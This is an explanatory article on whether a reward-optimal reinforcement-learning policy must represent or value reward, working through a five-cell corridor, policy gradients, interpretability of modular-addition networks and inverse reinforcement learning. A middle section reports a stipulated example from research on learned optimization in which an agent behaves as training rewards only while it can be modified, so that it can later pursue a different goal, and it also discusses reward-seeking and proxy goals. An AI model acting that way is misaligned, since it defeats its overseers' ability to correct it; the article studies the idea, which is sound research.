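# Whether a reward-optimal policy must internally represent or value reward

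## What do optimality, representing reward and valuing reward mean?

Reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns how to act from a numerical score, called the reward, that follows its actions. Researchers have used it to build backgammon players and robot controllers and, more recently, to shape the behaviour of large language models. Training produces a policy, which is a rule that maps what the agent has observed to an action or to probabilities over actions. A policy is reward-optimal if no other policy has a higher expected reward in the same environment.

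Textbooks often describe the resulting agent as one whose goal is to maximise reward. This is harmless as shorthand for what the agent does. Taken literally, it means that something inside the agent represents reward, or that reward is what the agent is trying to get. Optimality is a property of behaviour, and AI safety researchers have argued since 2019 over how far it supports either literal reading. A similar problem arises in biology, since natural selection favours organisms that reproduce well, and most of those organisms have no concept of reproductive success.

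### Rewards, returns and optimal policies

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities (for each state and action, the chance of each possible next state), a reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and below 1. "Markov" means that the present state and action settle those chances, with no further influence from the past. An agent following a policy collects a stream of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and the return adds them up, with later rewards counting for less:

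R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

A policy's value function V gives the expected return from a state if the agent follows the policy from there on. The action-value function Q gives the expected return from taking a given action in a state and following the policy afterwards. An optimal policy has a V at least as high as any other policy's in every state. Regret is the amount by which a policy's V falls below an optimal policy's.

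For example, suppose an agent in a corridor of five cells can move one cell left or right, except that moving left in cell 1 leaves it where it is. Entering cell 5 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode (one complete run). All other moves give no reward, and γ is 0.9. If the agent always moves right, it gets the reward on its first move from cell 4, so V is 1. From cell 3 the reward comes one step later and counts for 0.9. From cell 2 it counts for 0.9², or 0.81, and from cell 1 for 0.9³, or 0.729. The third column shows the values if the agent moves left once and then always moves right.

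| Cell | Q for moving right | Q for moving left | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.729 | 0.656 | 0.729 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.656 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.81 | 1 |

Moving right earns the most in every row. An agent in cell 1 that bumps into the wall once before moving right earns 0.656 instead of the possible 0.729, a regret of 0.073. Delay lowers the return here only because of the discount. With γ = 1, the agent could bump into the wall a hundred times and still collect the full reward.

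Comparing single detours does not yet exclude some more elaborate policy, perhaps one that remembers where it has been. For that one needs the Bellman optimality equation,

V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ],

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. In words, the best expected return from a state equals the immediate reward of the best action plus the discounted best expected return from wherever that action leads. The lecture notes *The Fundamental Theorem* contain a proof that, when states and actions are finite in number, exactly one function V satisfies this equation, and that it gives the highest expected return that any policy can reach, with or without memory. A policy that always picks a maximising action is then optimal. The numbers 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1 satisfy the equation, so "move right" is optimal in all four cells. It is also the only optimal choice,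 because no row of the table has a tie. Larger problems often do have ties, and listing the same action twice under two names is enough to create one.

A policy affects expected return only through the probabilities with which it picks actions in each state. Two devices that pick actions with the same probabilities in every state therefore have the same expected return, even if they are built differently, and if one is optimal, so is the other.

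### The learning algorithm and the policy

Much of the confusion about reward comes from treating a learning algorithm and the policy it learns as one agent. A learning algorithm is the procedure that changes a policy in response to reward. In the corridor, one such algorithm keeps a table of estimated Q, starting with every entry at zero. After each move, it replaces the entry for that move with the reward just received plus 0.9 times the best entry for the cell the agent has reached. Suppose each episode starts in cell 1 and the agent wanders until it finds cell 5. At the end of the first episode, the entry for moving right in cell 4 becomes 1. During the second, the entry for moving right in cell 3 becomes 0.9, and by the end of the fourth, the entry for moving right in cell 1 is 0.729. An engineer can now read off the better move in each cell, write four arrows on a card and throw the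 table away. The card is an optimal policy, and it doesn't contain the estimates, which were part of the learning algorithm.

A cruder algorithm uses no such estimates. It tries all sixteen ways of assigning "left" or "right" to the four cells, starting the agent in cell 1 each time, and keeps the one that earns the most reward. Fifteen earn nothing, because a single "left" sends the agent back and forth forever or, in cell 1, keeps it against the wall. The sixteenth, "right" in every cell, earns 0.729, so the search ends with the same four arrows.

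In both procedures, reward changes the algorithm. Vladimir Mikulik observed in *Utility ≠ Reward* (2019) that, in the standard arrangement, a policy makes each decision without using the reward signal, which only adjusts the policy between decisions. Another essay, *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, compares training to asking a hundred dogs to sit and breeding from those that do. This eventually produces a dog that sits on command, even though no dog ever received a biscuit.

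Mikulik then infers that the reward function cannot be the policy's objective, because nothing can pursue what it has no direct access to. Read literally, this seems too strong. People work for a posthumous reputation they will never observe, and a policy could predict reward and aim at it without ever receiving any. (Some designs also give the policy past rewards as an input.) The safer conclusion is that a policy can aim at reward only through something it has learned about reward. Mikulik also allows that the learned objective may be an accurate representation of reward.

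### Four claims about a reward-maximising policy

Someone who calls a policy a reward maximiser may mean that it behaves as if it maximised reward. They may mean that it carries information about reward, so that an observer could work out facts about reward from its internal states or behaviour. They may mean that it explicitly represents reward or expected return in an identifiable internal state that it uses to choose actions. Or they may mean that it values reward, in the sense that reward motivates it and it would pursue reward rather than reward's usual causes if the two no longer occurred together. Each of the first three can be true of an agent in the corridor while the next is false.

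A wind-up toy that can only roll to the right is optimal in the corridor, so it behaves as if it maximised reward. But it would still roll to the right if the reward were at the left-hand end, or if there were no reward, so examining the toy reveals nothing about where the reward is or whether there is one. An observer who already knew that the toy was optimal could rule out some arrangements of reward, but only because that knowledge already includes information about reward.

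The card with four arrows differs from the toy in how it was made. If the reward had been at the left-hand end, training would have produced arrows pointing left, so anyone who knows how the card was made can tell from it which end has the reward. They cannot tell much more, since a reward of 100 would have produced the same arrows. But no mark on the card stands for reward or return, and an agent that follows it only looks up the arrow for its cell. If the arrows counted as a compressed representation of reward, so would every product of successful training, and the term would no longer distinguish anything.

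Now suppose the agent has the whole table of Q, compares the two values for its cell, and takes the action with the larger one. This agent does use an explicit representation of expected return. Suppose we then stop the learning algorithm, remove the reward from cell 5, reward bumping into the wall in cell 1 instead, and post a notice of the change. The agent still walks to cell 5, because its table has no entry for notices. It would be fair to say that an agent values reward but is misinformed if new evidence could correct its beliefs, but this agent has nothing for evidence to correct. Philosophers disagree about how much more than such a table an agent needs in order to want something.

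*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives a sharper example, in which the agent is correctly informed. Training rewards an agent on a three-by-three grid for reaching corner A quickly, but the agent's own objective is to reach corner B in as many episodes as possible. There are five episodes, and the agent knows that the training process can modify it only after the first two. If it goes to B during training, the process will alter it to go to A from then on, and it will have reached B only once. If it goes to A twice, it will escape modification and can reach B in the remaining three episodes. It therefore goes to A in the first two, using an accurate representation of what training rewards to pursue a different objective. The paper distinguishes an agent that has internalised the training objective as its own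 aim from one that only models that objective as a fact about its surroundings. The agent's knowledge and aim are stipulated, so the example shows that this combination is coherent, but not how often training produces it.

The four claims do not form a sequence in which each implies the ones before it. For example, an agent may value reward but be bad at getting it. If it wrongly believes that bumping into the wall in cell 1 gives reward, it will keep bumping into the wall and receive none.

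### The reward signal and the rewarded outcome

"Reward" can also mean either the rewarded outcome or the reward signal. The model doesn't distinguish between them because it uses a single symbol, r, for whatever follows a given action in a given state. In a physical corridor, a pressure plate in cell 5 would send the number 1 to the training program. The agent's arrival in cell 5 is the rewarded outcome, and the number is the reward signal. If the plate jams, the outcome occurs without the signal.

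The signal can also occur without the outcome. Suppose that a loose wire behind the wall in cell 1 sends the same number, and ends the episode, whenever the agent bumps into the wall. Take two agents that both understand the wiring. One aims to reach cell 5 and still moves right from every cell. The other agent values reward, so it moves left from cell 1, where bumping into the wall yields 1 at once and walking to cell 5 yields 0.729. It also moves left from cell 2, where going to the wall yields 0.9 and going to cell 5 yields 0.81. From cells 3 and 4 the plate is nearer, so it still moves right. Without the wire, the two agents make identical moves in every cell and both are optimal.

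Training can also instil an attachment to a proxy, a feature that has coincided with reward so far but can diverge from it. In introducing a July 2026 study, OpenAI described an earlier agent that earned its reward by collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right rather than to seek the coin. OpenAI treats the reward process itself as a proxy for what designers intend, and calls a model reward-seeking if it pursues what its grader (the process that scores its output) rewards instead of what its designers intended. A model can be reward-seeking in this sense without valuing reward. The agent on the grid, for example, does what its grader rewards for two episodes while aiming for corner B.

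### Where the dispute comes from

The grid is part of a larger argument in which Hubinger and colleagues separate what a system is *optimised to do* from what, if anything, it *optimises for*. They count a system as an optimiser only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. On this definition, inputs and outputs alone cannot show whether a system is an optimiser. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle because a designer searched for a shape that would, but the cap is not an optimiser because it runs no search of its own. When training does produce an optimiser, there are two objectives. The training process uses the base objective, which in reinforcement learning is usually expected return, to select among policies. The trained system uses the mesa-objective (from a Greek word for "below") to select among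 its own outputs. Training favours systems that score well on the base objective in the situations that training contains, so it would not weed out a mesa-objective that agrees with the base objective only in those situations.

Their example is an agent that learns to find the exit door in a series of mazes where every door is red. Mikulik, one of the paper's authors, considers what might happen in new mazes with blue doors and scattered red objects. The agent might go to the doors, flounder, or competently make its way to the red objects. In the last case, its skill has carried over to the new mazes, but its objective is not the one its designers rewarded. He also loosens the paper's definition somewhat, because he is worried about a system competently pursuing a goal, whether or not it does so by explicit search. He concedes that if a policy were optimal in every situation it could ever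 meet, its internal aim would be an academic matter. But developers know, at best, that it is optimal in the situations used in training, and its behaviour in other situations depends on what it has learned to pursue.

In 2022 the alignment researcher Alex Turner went further and denied that trained policies will by default have reward itself as their main aim, though he expected generally intelligent ones to care about it in a weaker, secondary way. He argued that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that these will mostly be about things such as doors, coins or rubbish bins. Critics answered that a sufficiently capable policy will understand its own training, including the reward, and might come to want reward for its own sake. *Two notions of a goal* (2025) revisits Turner's claim by distinguishing the states an agent acts to bring about from the measure of success that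 shapes the agent. People keep learning all their lives, so they are still being shaped while they pursue their goals. A policy whose training has ended still acts to bring about certain states, but it is no longer being shaped, and the machinery that issued the reward may no longer exist.

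## Can different internal mechanisms produce the same optimal policy?

The card with four arrows and the full Q-table are equally good in the corridor, because return depends only on what the agent does. The main argument against inferring that an optimal policy represents reward starts from this fact. Optimality constrains a function from inputs to actions, and there are usually many ways to compute the same function. If even one of them makes no use of reward, optimality alone does not require a representation of reward.

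### Five mechanisms for one corridor

The simplest mechanism, like the wind-up toy, always outputs "right", so it doesn't need a sensor to detect which cell it is in. The card, or lookup table, needs one because it has a separate entry for each cell.

The Q-comparer uses the eight-entry table of Q. In cell 2, it compares 0.81 for moving right with 0.6561 for moving left. Storing V instead would halve the number of entries, but V alone doesn't specify which action to take, as Shen (2023) points out in *Reinforcement Learning Cont'd*. An agent in cell 2 that knows V is 0.729 in cell 1 and 0.9 in cell 3 can't use these values to choose a move unless it also knows which move leads to which cell.

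A planner has that knowledge. It stores the discount factor, a model that gives the next cell for each cell and action, and a reward function that assigns 1 to moving right from cell 4 and 0 to everything else. It stores no arrows and no Q. In cell 2, it calculates that three moves to the right would reach cell 5, so the reward would be discounted to 0.9², or 0.81. If it moved left first, it would need four more moves from cell 1, and the reward would be discounted to 0.9⁴, or 0.6561. These are the same two numbers that the Q-comparer looked up, but the planner calculates them and can discard them after choosing "right".

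Finally, an agent could aim, in a loose sense, only to move right. It scores each possible next move 1 if the move is to the right and 0 otherwise, then takes the move with the higher score. This aim concerns neither cell 5 nor the reward signal. It has to be limited to the next move, because an agent that aimed to make as many rightward moves as possible in the whole episode would avoid cell 5, where the episode ends, and step back and forth in the corridor forever.

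| Mechanism | What it stores | What it does in cell 2 | Moves from cells 1, 2, 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | One action | Outputs "right" | Right, right, right, right |
| Lookup table | Four actions, one per cell | Reads the entry for cell 2 | Right, right, right, right |
| Q-comparer | Eight values of Q | Compares 0.81 with 0.6561 | Right, right, right, right |
| Planner | A model, a reward function and γ | Calculates 0.81 and 0.6561, then compares them | Right, right, right, right |
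| Agent that wants to move right | A score for each direction | Compares 1 with 0 | Right, right, right, right |

The last column is the same in every row, so an observer could not identify the mechanism from a record of moves in this corridor, however long. Timing the moves might help, since the planner has more to compute, but the standard model does not penalize thinking time. Only the Q-comparer and the planner explicitly represent reward or expected return.

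The difference between them matters when an engineer has to update the agent. Suppose the reward moves to the wall in cell 1 again. In the planner, the engineer changes two numbers in the reward function, and the agent then walks left from every cell. In the Q-comparer, all eight entries are now wrong. The constant policy has no entry for reward that the engineer could change.

### How much must an optimal policy distinguish?

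The theory of state abstraction in reinforcement learning makes part of this argument exact. A state abstraction sorts states into groups, and the agent sees only the group. In 2006 Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman defined five kinds of abstraction, which differ in what the states within a group must have in common. The table below lists their definitions from strictest to loosest, as restated in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022). The right-hand column applies them to the four cells in which the agent has a choice.

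| States can share a group only if they have the same | Fewest groups in the corridor |
|---|---|
| Immediate reward for each action, and chances of moving into each group | 4 |
| Q for each action, whatever policy the agent follows afterwards | 4 |
| Q for each action, if the agent acts optimally afterwards | 4 |
| Optimal action and V | 4 |
| Optimal action | 1 |

Li, Walsh and Littman proved that a grouping that meets any of these requirements also meets all the looser ones. V is different in all four cells, so any grouping that preserves it needs four groups, and the stricter requirements can't need fewer. Cells 1 and 2 come closest to having the same Q, since moving left is worth 0.6561 in both, but moving right is worth 0.729 in one and 0.81 in the other. An agent that holds the correct Q for each cell must therefore be able to tell all four cells apart. The optimal action is the same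 in every cell, however, so an agent that only has to act optimally can treat them all as one.

In other environments, the groups grow in stages as the abstraction has to preserve less. Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, describe a grid where the state consists of a column, a row, a colour and a counter. The agent can move or raise the colour, and the penalty for raising it is larger the higher the colour already is. An abstraction has to keep the column, row and colour to preserve Q. It needs only the column and row to preserve the best action and its value, because colour affects only the penalty for an action that isn't worth taking. It needs only the column to preserve the best action alone.

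An abstraction can contain enough information to act well but too little to work out how. Walsh and colleagues report that planning or learning Q on groups of states that share only an optimal action can lead to a bad policy. Suppose that in room 1, leaving gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, while wandering gives 0.5 and takes the agent to room 2. In room 2, leaving gives 0.1 and ends the episode, while wandering gives nothing and the agent stays there. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, leaving is optimal in both rooms. If a planner treats the two rooms as one and averages their rewards, leaving appears to be worth 0.55, while wandering appears to give 0.25 on every move forever, for a discounted total of 2.5. The planner therefore wanders, and from room 1 it collects 0.5 instead of 1.

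A learning procedure may therefore need to track differences in return that the finished policy does not need. Walsh and colleagues add that methods that search directly among policies may still succeed with the coarser groups.

### How can reward shape a policy that never receives it?

One such method is the policy gradient, and its basic version is called REINFORCE. The policy is a function with adjustable numbers, or parameters, written θ. It takes in a state s and gives out a probability π(a | s) for each action a. Training repeats three steps:

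1. Run the current policy for a batch of N episodes, recording the states, the actions and the return R of each episode.
2. For every action taken, calculate how a small change in each parameter would alter the logarithm of that action's probability. This is the gradient ∇ log π(a | s).
3. Add up these gradients within each episode, multiply the sum by that episode's return, average over the batch, and move the parameters a small step in the resulting direction.

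In symbols, the direction is

∇J(θ) ≈ (1/N) Σᵢ Rᵢ Σₜ ∇ log π(aᵢₜ | sᵢₜ),

where J is the policy's expected return, i runs over episodes and t over the steps in an episode. The logarithm is there for a reason. The probability of a whole episode is the chance of its starting state multiplied by the probabilities of all the agent's actions and all the environment's responses. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and only the terms for the agent's actions depend on θ. The rest drop out, so the algorithm doesn't need to know how the environment works, or what the reward function is. It needs only the returns that came in.

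Stanford's lecture slides *Policy Gradients* describe the result as imitation weighted by reward. Ordinary imitation learning uses the same gradient to make a policy more likely to copy a demonstrator's actions. Here the policy copies its own past actions, more strongly when the return was high.

The smallest possible policy for the corridor has one parameter, θ, and the same probability of moving right in every cell, p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The gradient of the log-probability is 1 − p for a move to the right and −p for a move to the left. Training starts with θ = 0, so p is 0.5. Suppose an episode begins in cell 3 and the agent moves right twice. The gradients add up to 1 and the return is 0.9, so with a step size of 1, θ becomes 0.9 and p rises to 0.71. If the agent had instead gone left once and then right three times, the gradients would still have added up to 1 (−0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5),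 but the return would have been 0.729 and p would have risen only to 0.67. The only effect of reward is to scale the update, which is larger for the faster route.

Over many episodes p climbs towards 1. Once θ is above zero, always taking the likelier move is exactly optimal, so an engineer can stop training long before p reaches 1 and have the agent do that. The policy never receives reward as data; the return only multiplies changes in θ during training. The parameter θ is not an estimate of return either, since it would keep growing with further training, while no return in the corridor can exceed 1.

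A common refinement is to subtract a constant called a baseline, often the average return, from each episode's return before multiplying. Episodes that did worse than average then push the policy away from the actions they contain. According to the Stanford slides, subtracting a baseline reduces the noise in the gradient without changing it on average. So if a designer added 100 to the return of every episode, training would on average push the parameters in the same direction as before, and the finished policy would not need to represent the 100.

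A policy can still represent reward. A large network might learn to estimate return when choosing an action, and if this earned more reward, training would strengthen that calculation. REINFORCE can train a policy without such an estimate, but finding out whether a given network has one requires examining its internals.

### Do networks that perform equally well compute differently?

The corridor is a toy case, and a person chose its mechanisms. Small networks that learn modular addition provide better evidence about what training does. Modular addition works like a clock, where three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. These networks learn from sums labelled with the right answer rather than from reward, but researchers have studied their internal mechanisms unusually closely.

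In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers, the type of network used in language models, to add numbers modulo 59. One network had ordinary attention, the component that combines information from different inputs, and another had its attention fixed at a constant. Both represented the numbers as points on circles and reached perfect accuracy, but Zhong and colleagues concluded that they added the numbers in different ways.

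In the "Clock" algorithm, the network adds angles. On a twelve-hour clock face, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. They add up to 390°, which is the same position as 30°, where 1 is. In the "Pizza" algorithm, the network finds the midpoint between the two numbers. Pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre of the circle, so the network only has to recognise the line. For 10 and 3, the line runs through 15° and 195°, and doubling either angle gives the position of 1. The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the clock, because their midpoint is always the centre. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the sums differ. The network compensates for this by using several circles with the numbers in different orders.

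Researchers can also use this weakness to detect the algorithm. If w is the angle between neighbouring numbers on a circle, the Clock formula gives each candidate answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)). The Pizza formula multiplies that by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which shrinks towards zero as a and b approach opposite sides. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the network with constant attention, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula for about 75%. They also built networks between the two designs, and found that the algorithm switched sharply from Pizza to Clock as they increased attention. These results cover only the networks they could classify, and only 34% of their one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles.

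Later work has complicated this evidence that training can lead to different algorithms for one task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that Clock and Pizza are two implementations of a single strategy, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. That theorem lets one identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each group of neurons narrows the answer down to a set of similar candidates, and the sets overlap at the right one. The paper compares Clock and Pizza to one search procedure that two programmers write with different data structures.

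Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, went further and denied that the Clock occurs in practice. They took a "Clock" network trained by Zhong and colleagues and, in the layer after attention, analysed all the neurons belonging to one circle together. The activity of these neurons formed the same flat disc as in the "Pizza" network, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99% of the variation. They did find a different arrangement, a doughnut-shaped surface that takes four dimensions to describe, in networks that received the two numbers side by side without first adding their representations together.

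Researchers have disagreed about how networks learn to combine permutations (reorderings of a list). McCracken and colleagues recount that one team explained the networks as multiplying matrices, while another trained networks under identical conditions and found that they sort permutations into subsets instead. Examining the inside of even a very small network therefore doesn't always settle which explanation is right, and explanations that conflict at the level of neurons may agree at the level of strategy.

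How finely to describe a mechanism depends on the question. At a coarse enough level, all five mechanisms in the corridor are the same because they all go right. But to tell whether an agent explicitly represents reward, we need a description detailed enough to show whether it consults an estimate of reward or return before it acts. At that level, the card and the Q-comparer are different.

### Does the argument show only what is possible?

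One objection is that this doesn't show what training is likely to produce. A lookup table for the corridor could exist, but so could many other mechanisms that nobody will ever find in a trained network.

The objection is sound, and later work on modular addition strengthens it. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues consider the Clock theoretically plausible but say it does not arise naturally. McCracken and colleagues point out that a network could do modular addition with a single circle, but that such networks barely separate the right answer from the wrong ones, and training rarely produces them. Evidently training reaches only a small part of the range of possible mechanisms. If it steers networks towards one strategy for addition, it might also steer policies towards one strategy for control, which might involve estimating return.

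Counting the possible mechanisms doesn't show that a policy representing reward would be a coincidence, even though reward is only one of countless things a policy could represent. A programmer can pad the constant policy with useless steps in infinitely many ways, and can do the same to the planner. Which kind is more common therefore depends on how much weight each program gets, and the weights have to come from facts about training and network design.

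Simplicity is one plausible source of weights, but it doesn't always favour the same mechanism. Shen remarks that a policy is often simpler than Q or V, and in the corridor nothing is simpler than always choosing "right". In chess, however, the rules and winning condition fit on a few pages, while a table of the best move in every position would be far too large to write down. A preference for short programs would then favour something much more like the planner.

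Because different internal mechanisms can produce the same optimal policy, the fact that a policy is optimal does not show that it represents reward. Estimating the probability that a particular trained policy lacks such a representation requires a further premise about the environment, the network or the training process.

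## What can be inferred about an agent's aims from its optimal behaviour?

In the corridor example, the reward was known but the agent's mechanism was not. Often, an observer can watch an agent for as long as they like and wants to work out its aims. Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring a reward function from behaviour. It usually assumes that the agent acts optimally for some reward function. Even under this favourable assumption, infinitely many reward functions fit the same policy.

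### Which rewards make "always move right" optimal?

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the result for rewards that depend only on the state in which the agent arrives. A policy π is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

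(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0.

R is a list of rewards, one for each state. P_π is a table whose entry in row s and column s′ is the chance that an agent following the policy moves from s to s′. P_a is the same table for an agent that takes action a everywhere. I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and γ is the discount factor. Because (I − γP_π)⁻¹ equals the sum I + γP_π + γ²P_π² + …, (I − γP_π)⁻¹R adds up the discounted rewards from each state onwards, including that state's own reward. Multiplying this by P_a gives Q for action a, and multiplying it by P_π gives Q for the policy's own action. Each line of the inequality therefore requires the policy's own action to be worth at least as much as a. By the Bellman equation, a policy is optimal if taking a different action once and then returning to the policy never does better.

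Applying this to the corridor requires a resting place after cell 5, where the agent stays forever without reward, so that cell 5 gives its reward only once. R is 1 for cell 5 and 0 elsewhere. If a is "left", the inequality compares the two columns of Q, and the differences are 0.0729 in cell 1, 0.1539 in cell 2, 0.171 in cell 3 and 0.19 in cell 4. They are zero in cell 5 and the resting place, where both actions have the same result. If a is "right", every difference is zero because the policy already goes right. A reward at the end therefore satisfies the inequality, and so does zero reward, which makes the left-hand side zero everywhere.

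A reward for each rightward move depends on the move rather than the state, so one has to compare the Q-values directly. If the reward is 1 for moving right and 0 for moving left, always moving right is not optimal. From cell 4, moving right gives 1 and ends the episode, while moving left and then right twice gives 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71. A reward of 0 for moving right and −1 for moving left fixes this, because an agent that always moves right gets 0 and any other agent gets less.

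The same device works for any deterministic policy, meaning one that never chooses at random. If the reward is 0 for whatever the policy does and −1 for anything else, that policy is the only optimal one. An agent that walks to cell 1 and bumps into the wall forever is optimal for a reward of this kind. A policy that does choose at random is optimal for a reward that is always 0, as is every other policy. Claiming only that an agent maximises some reward function therefore rules out no behaviour.

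### Reward shaping

Engineers make deliberate use of some of this ambiguity. When the only reward is at the far end of a long corridor, a learner has nothing to go on until it first gets there, so designers add intermediate rewards. This is called reward shaping, and it can go wrong, as paying 1 for every rightward move does. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) showed in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* how to do it safely. Choose any number Φ(s), called a potential, for each state, with 0 for states where the episode ends. Then add

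γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. The agent gains γΦ(s′) on entering a state and loses Φ(s′) one step later on leaving it, and after discounting these amounts cancel. All that remains is −Φ for the starting state, which is the same whatever the agent does.

The shaped rewards can look very different from the originals. Let Φ be 1, 2, 3 and 4 in cells 1 to 4, and 0 in cell 5. The reward for moving right is then 0.8 from cell 1, 0.7 from cell 2 and 0.6 from cell 3, but −3 from cell 4 into cell 5. Entering cell 5 is still optimal, although someone who saw only these rewards might take it for a trap. From cell 4, entering it directly gives a discounted return of −3, compared with −3.19 for stepping left first and then heading for cell 5, and −4 for pacing between cells 3 and 4 forever.

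If Φ is instead set equal to V, every move to the right earns a reward of 0, and moves to the left incur penalties of 0.0729, 0.1539, 0.171 and 0.19. Rewarding the agent for reaching the end and penalising it for moving left therefore make the same policy optimal, although in ordinary language they describe different aims.

Ng and his co-authors also proved that no other kind of addition is safe unless one knows something about the environment. In a single known environment, the reward can vary more without changing the optimal policies, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows exactly how much. One can choose any number as V for each state, then give each optimal action the reward that makes its Q equal to V, and every other action any reward that makes its Q lower than V. This procedure yields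 exactly the reward functions that have the same optimal policies.

The remaining ambiguity about the reward function causes problems when the environment changes. In the corridor, moving right from cell 3 never lands the agent in cell 1, so a reward of 1,000 for that event would fit the observed behaviour. If someone installs a trapdoor that sometimes drops the agent from cell 3 to cell 1, it matters a great deal whether the inferred reward function includes the 1,000. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the transition probabilities have changed, the expected immediate reward of an action could be anything, even if the observer knew the agent's Q exactly in the old environment. This result requires that rewards can depend on the state an action leads to.

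### What does more observation buy?

Amin and Singh distinguish ambiguity about an agent's rewards that no observation could remove from ambiguity that a better experiment would remove. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number never changes which policies are optimal. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change them either, provided the agent keeps receiving it after reaching the resting place. They treat reward functions that differ only in these ways as the same, and resolve the remaining ambiguity by letting the observer redesign the environment at will.

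For example, the observer can set up cells 2 and 3 so that one action keeps the agent in its current cell and another moves it to the other cell. If the agent stays in cell 2, that cell gives it at least as much reward as cell 3. The observer can find the best and worst cells through a knockout tournament of such comparisons. For each remaining cell, the observer offers a choice between staying there forever and a gamble that sends the agent permanently to the worst cell with probability α and otherwise to the best. The value of α at which the agent switches between the two options determines the cell's reward relative to the best and worst. Each trial halves the uncertainty, and the observer can test all the cells at once, so ten trials place every cell on a scale from 0 to 1 to within about a thousandth.

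Few observers have such powers. In a simulation by Amin and Singh, the observer could only build walls in a ten-by-ten grid, where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, even the best estimate was off by more than 5 on at least one square.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, need only two environments, or even one environment and two discount factors. But they assume a different kind of agent, one that maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping its actions unpredictable. A number λ sets the size of the bonus. Such an agent takes every action at least occasionally, with probability

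π(a | s) = exp[(Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ],

where Q and V include the bonus. Its occasional bad moves are informative. A deterministic agent in cell 2 shows only that right is better than left, whereas the ratio of right to left moves in this agent shows how much better.

One such policy still leaves a free number for each state. The observer can choose any V, and exactly one reward function will then fit:

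r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

Q combines the immediate reward with the value of what comes later, and a second discount factor helps to distinguish the two. Suppose one agent receives a reward of 1 for entering cell 5 and another receives equivalent penalties for moving left. When γ is 0.9, they behave identically. When γ is 0, only the immediate reward affects their choices. With λ at 0.1, the first agent then moves right from cell 1 only half the time, because neither move gives it a reward there, while the second moves right 67% of the time.

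Cao and colleagues prove that two policies are enough if the two decision problems are "value-distinguishing", which roughly means that the observer cannot make up for a change to V in one problem by changing V in the other. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) replaces this condition with an equivalent one that is easier to check. With two actions and two discount factors, the difference between the two actions' transition tables must have one fewer independent row than there are states. The corridor meets this condition if the agent never leaves cell 5, since there are five states and the rows for cells 1 to 4 are independent.

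| | Amin and Singh | Cao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reward may depend on | The state | The state and the action |
| The agent is | Exactly optimal in every environment | Optimal for reward plus the bonus, with λ known |
| The observer sees | Its full policy in environments of the observer's own design | Full policies in two value-distinguishing problems, with known transition probabilities and discount factors |
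| The observer recovers | Any non-constant reward, as closely as desired, up to scale and an added constant | The reward, up to an added constant |

Both results assume that the reward stays the same while the rest changes. Neither method would reveal much about an agent that always moves right in an unaltered corridor, because it does so whether γ is 0.9 or 0.5.

This sort of experiment cannot reveal some aims. Rolland and colleagues show that if part of the state changes independently of everything else, including the agent's actions, no number of observed agents is enough to identify the reward. For example, a person who loves sunshine but cannot change the weather may behave exactly like someone who is indifferent to sunshine.

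### What if the agent is not rational?

So far the agent has been assumed to be good at getting what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe an agent by a reward function and a planner, a rule that turns a reward function into a policy and includes any biases the agent has. For any reward function, there is a planner that ignores it and produces the observed behaviour. So without some assumption about the planner, behaviour cannot rule out any reward function.

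An agent that walks to cell 5 may want to get there and plan well, or it may want to avoid cell 5 and plan as badly as possible, always choosing the worst action by its own values. Both agents would make the same moves in every possible environment, so Amin and Singh's remedy of observing the agent in different environments can't tell them apart.

An observer cannot dismiss the perverse agent as a needlessly complicated explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward function and planner. By this measure, the perverse agent needs only a slightly longer program, with one minus sign added in front of the reward and another in front of the planner. Some of the simplest explanations are also useless, such as an agent that takes the largest immediate reward and is rewarded for whatever it actually does. They conclude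 that an observer must bring assumptions about what counts as a reasonable aim or a reasonable mistake, and cannot learn these from behaviour.

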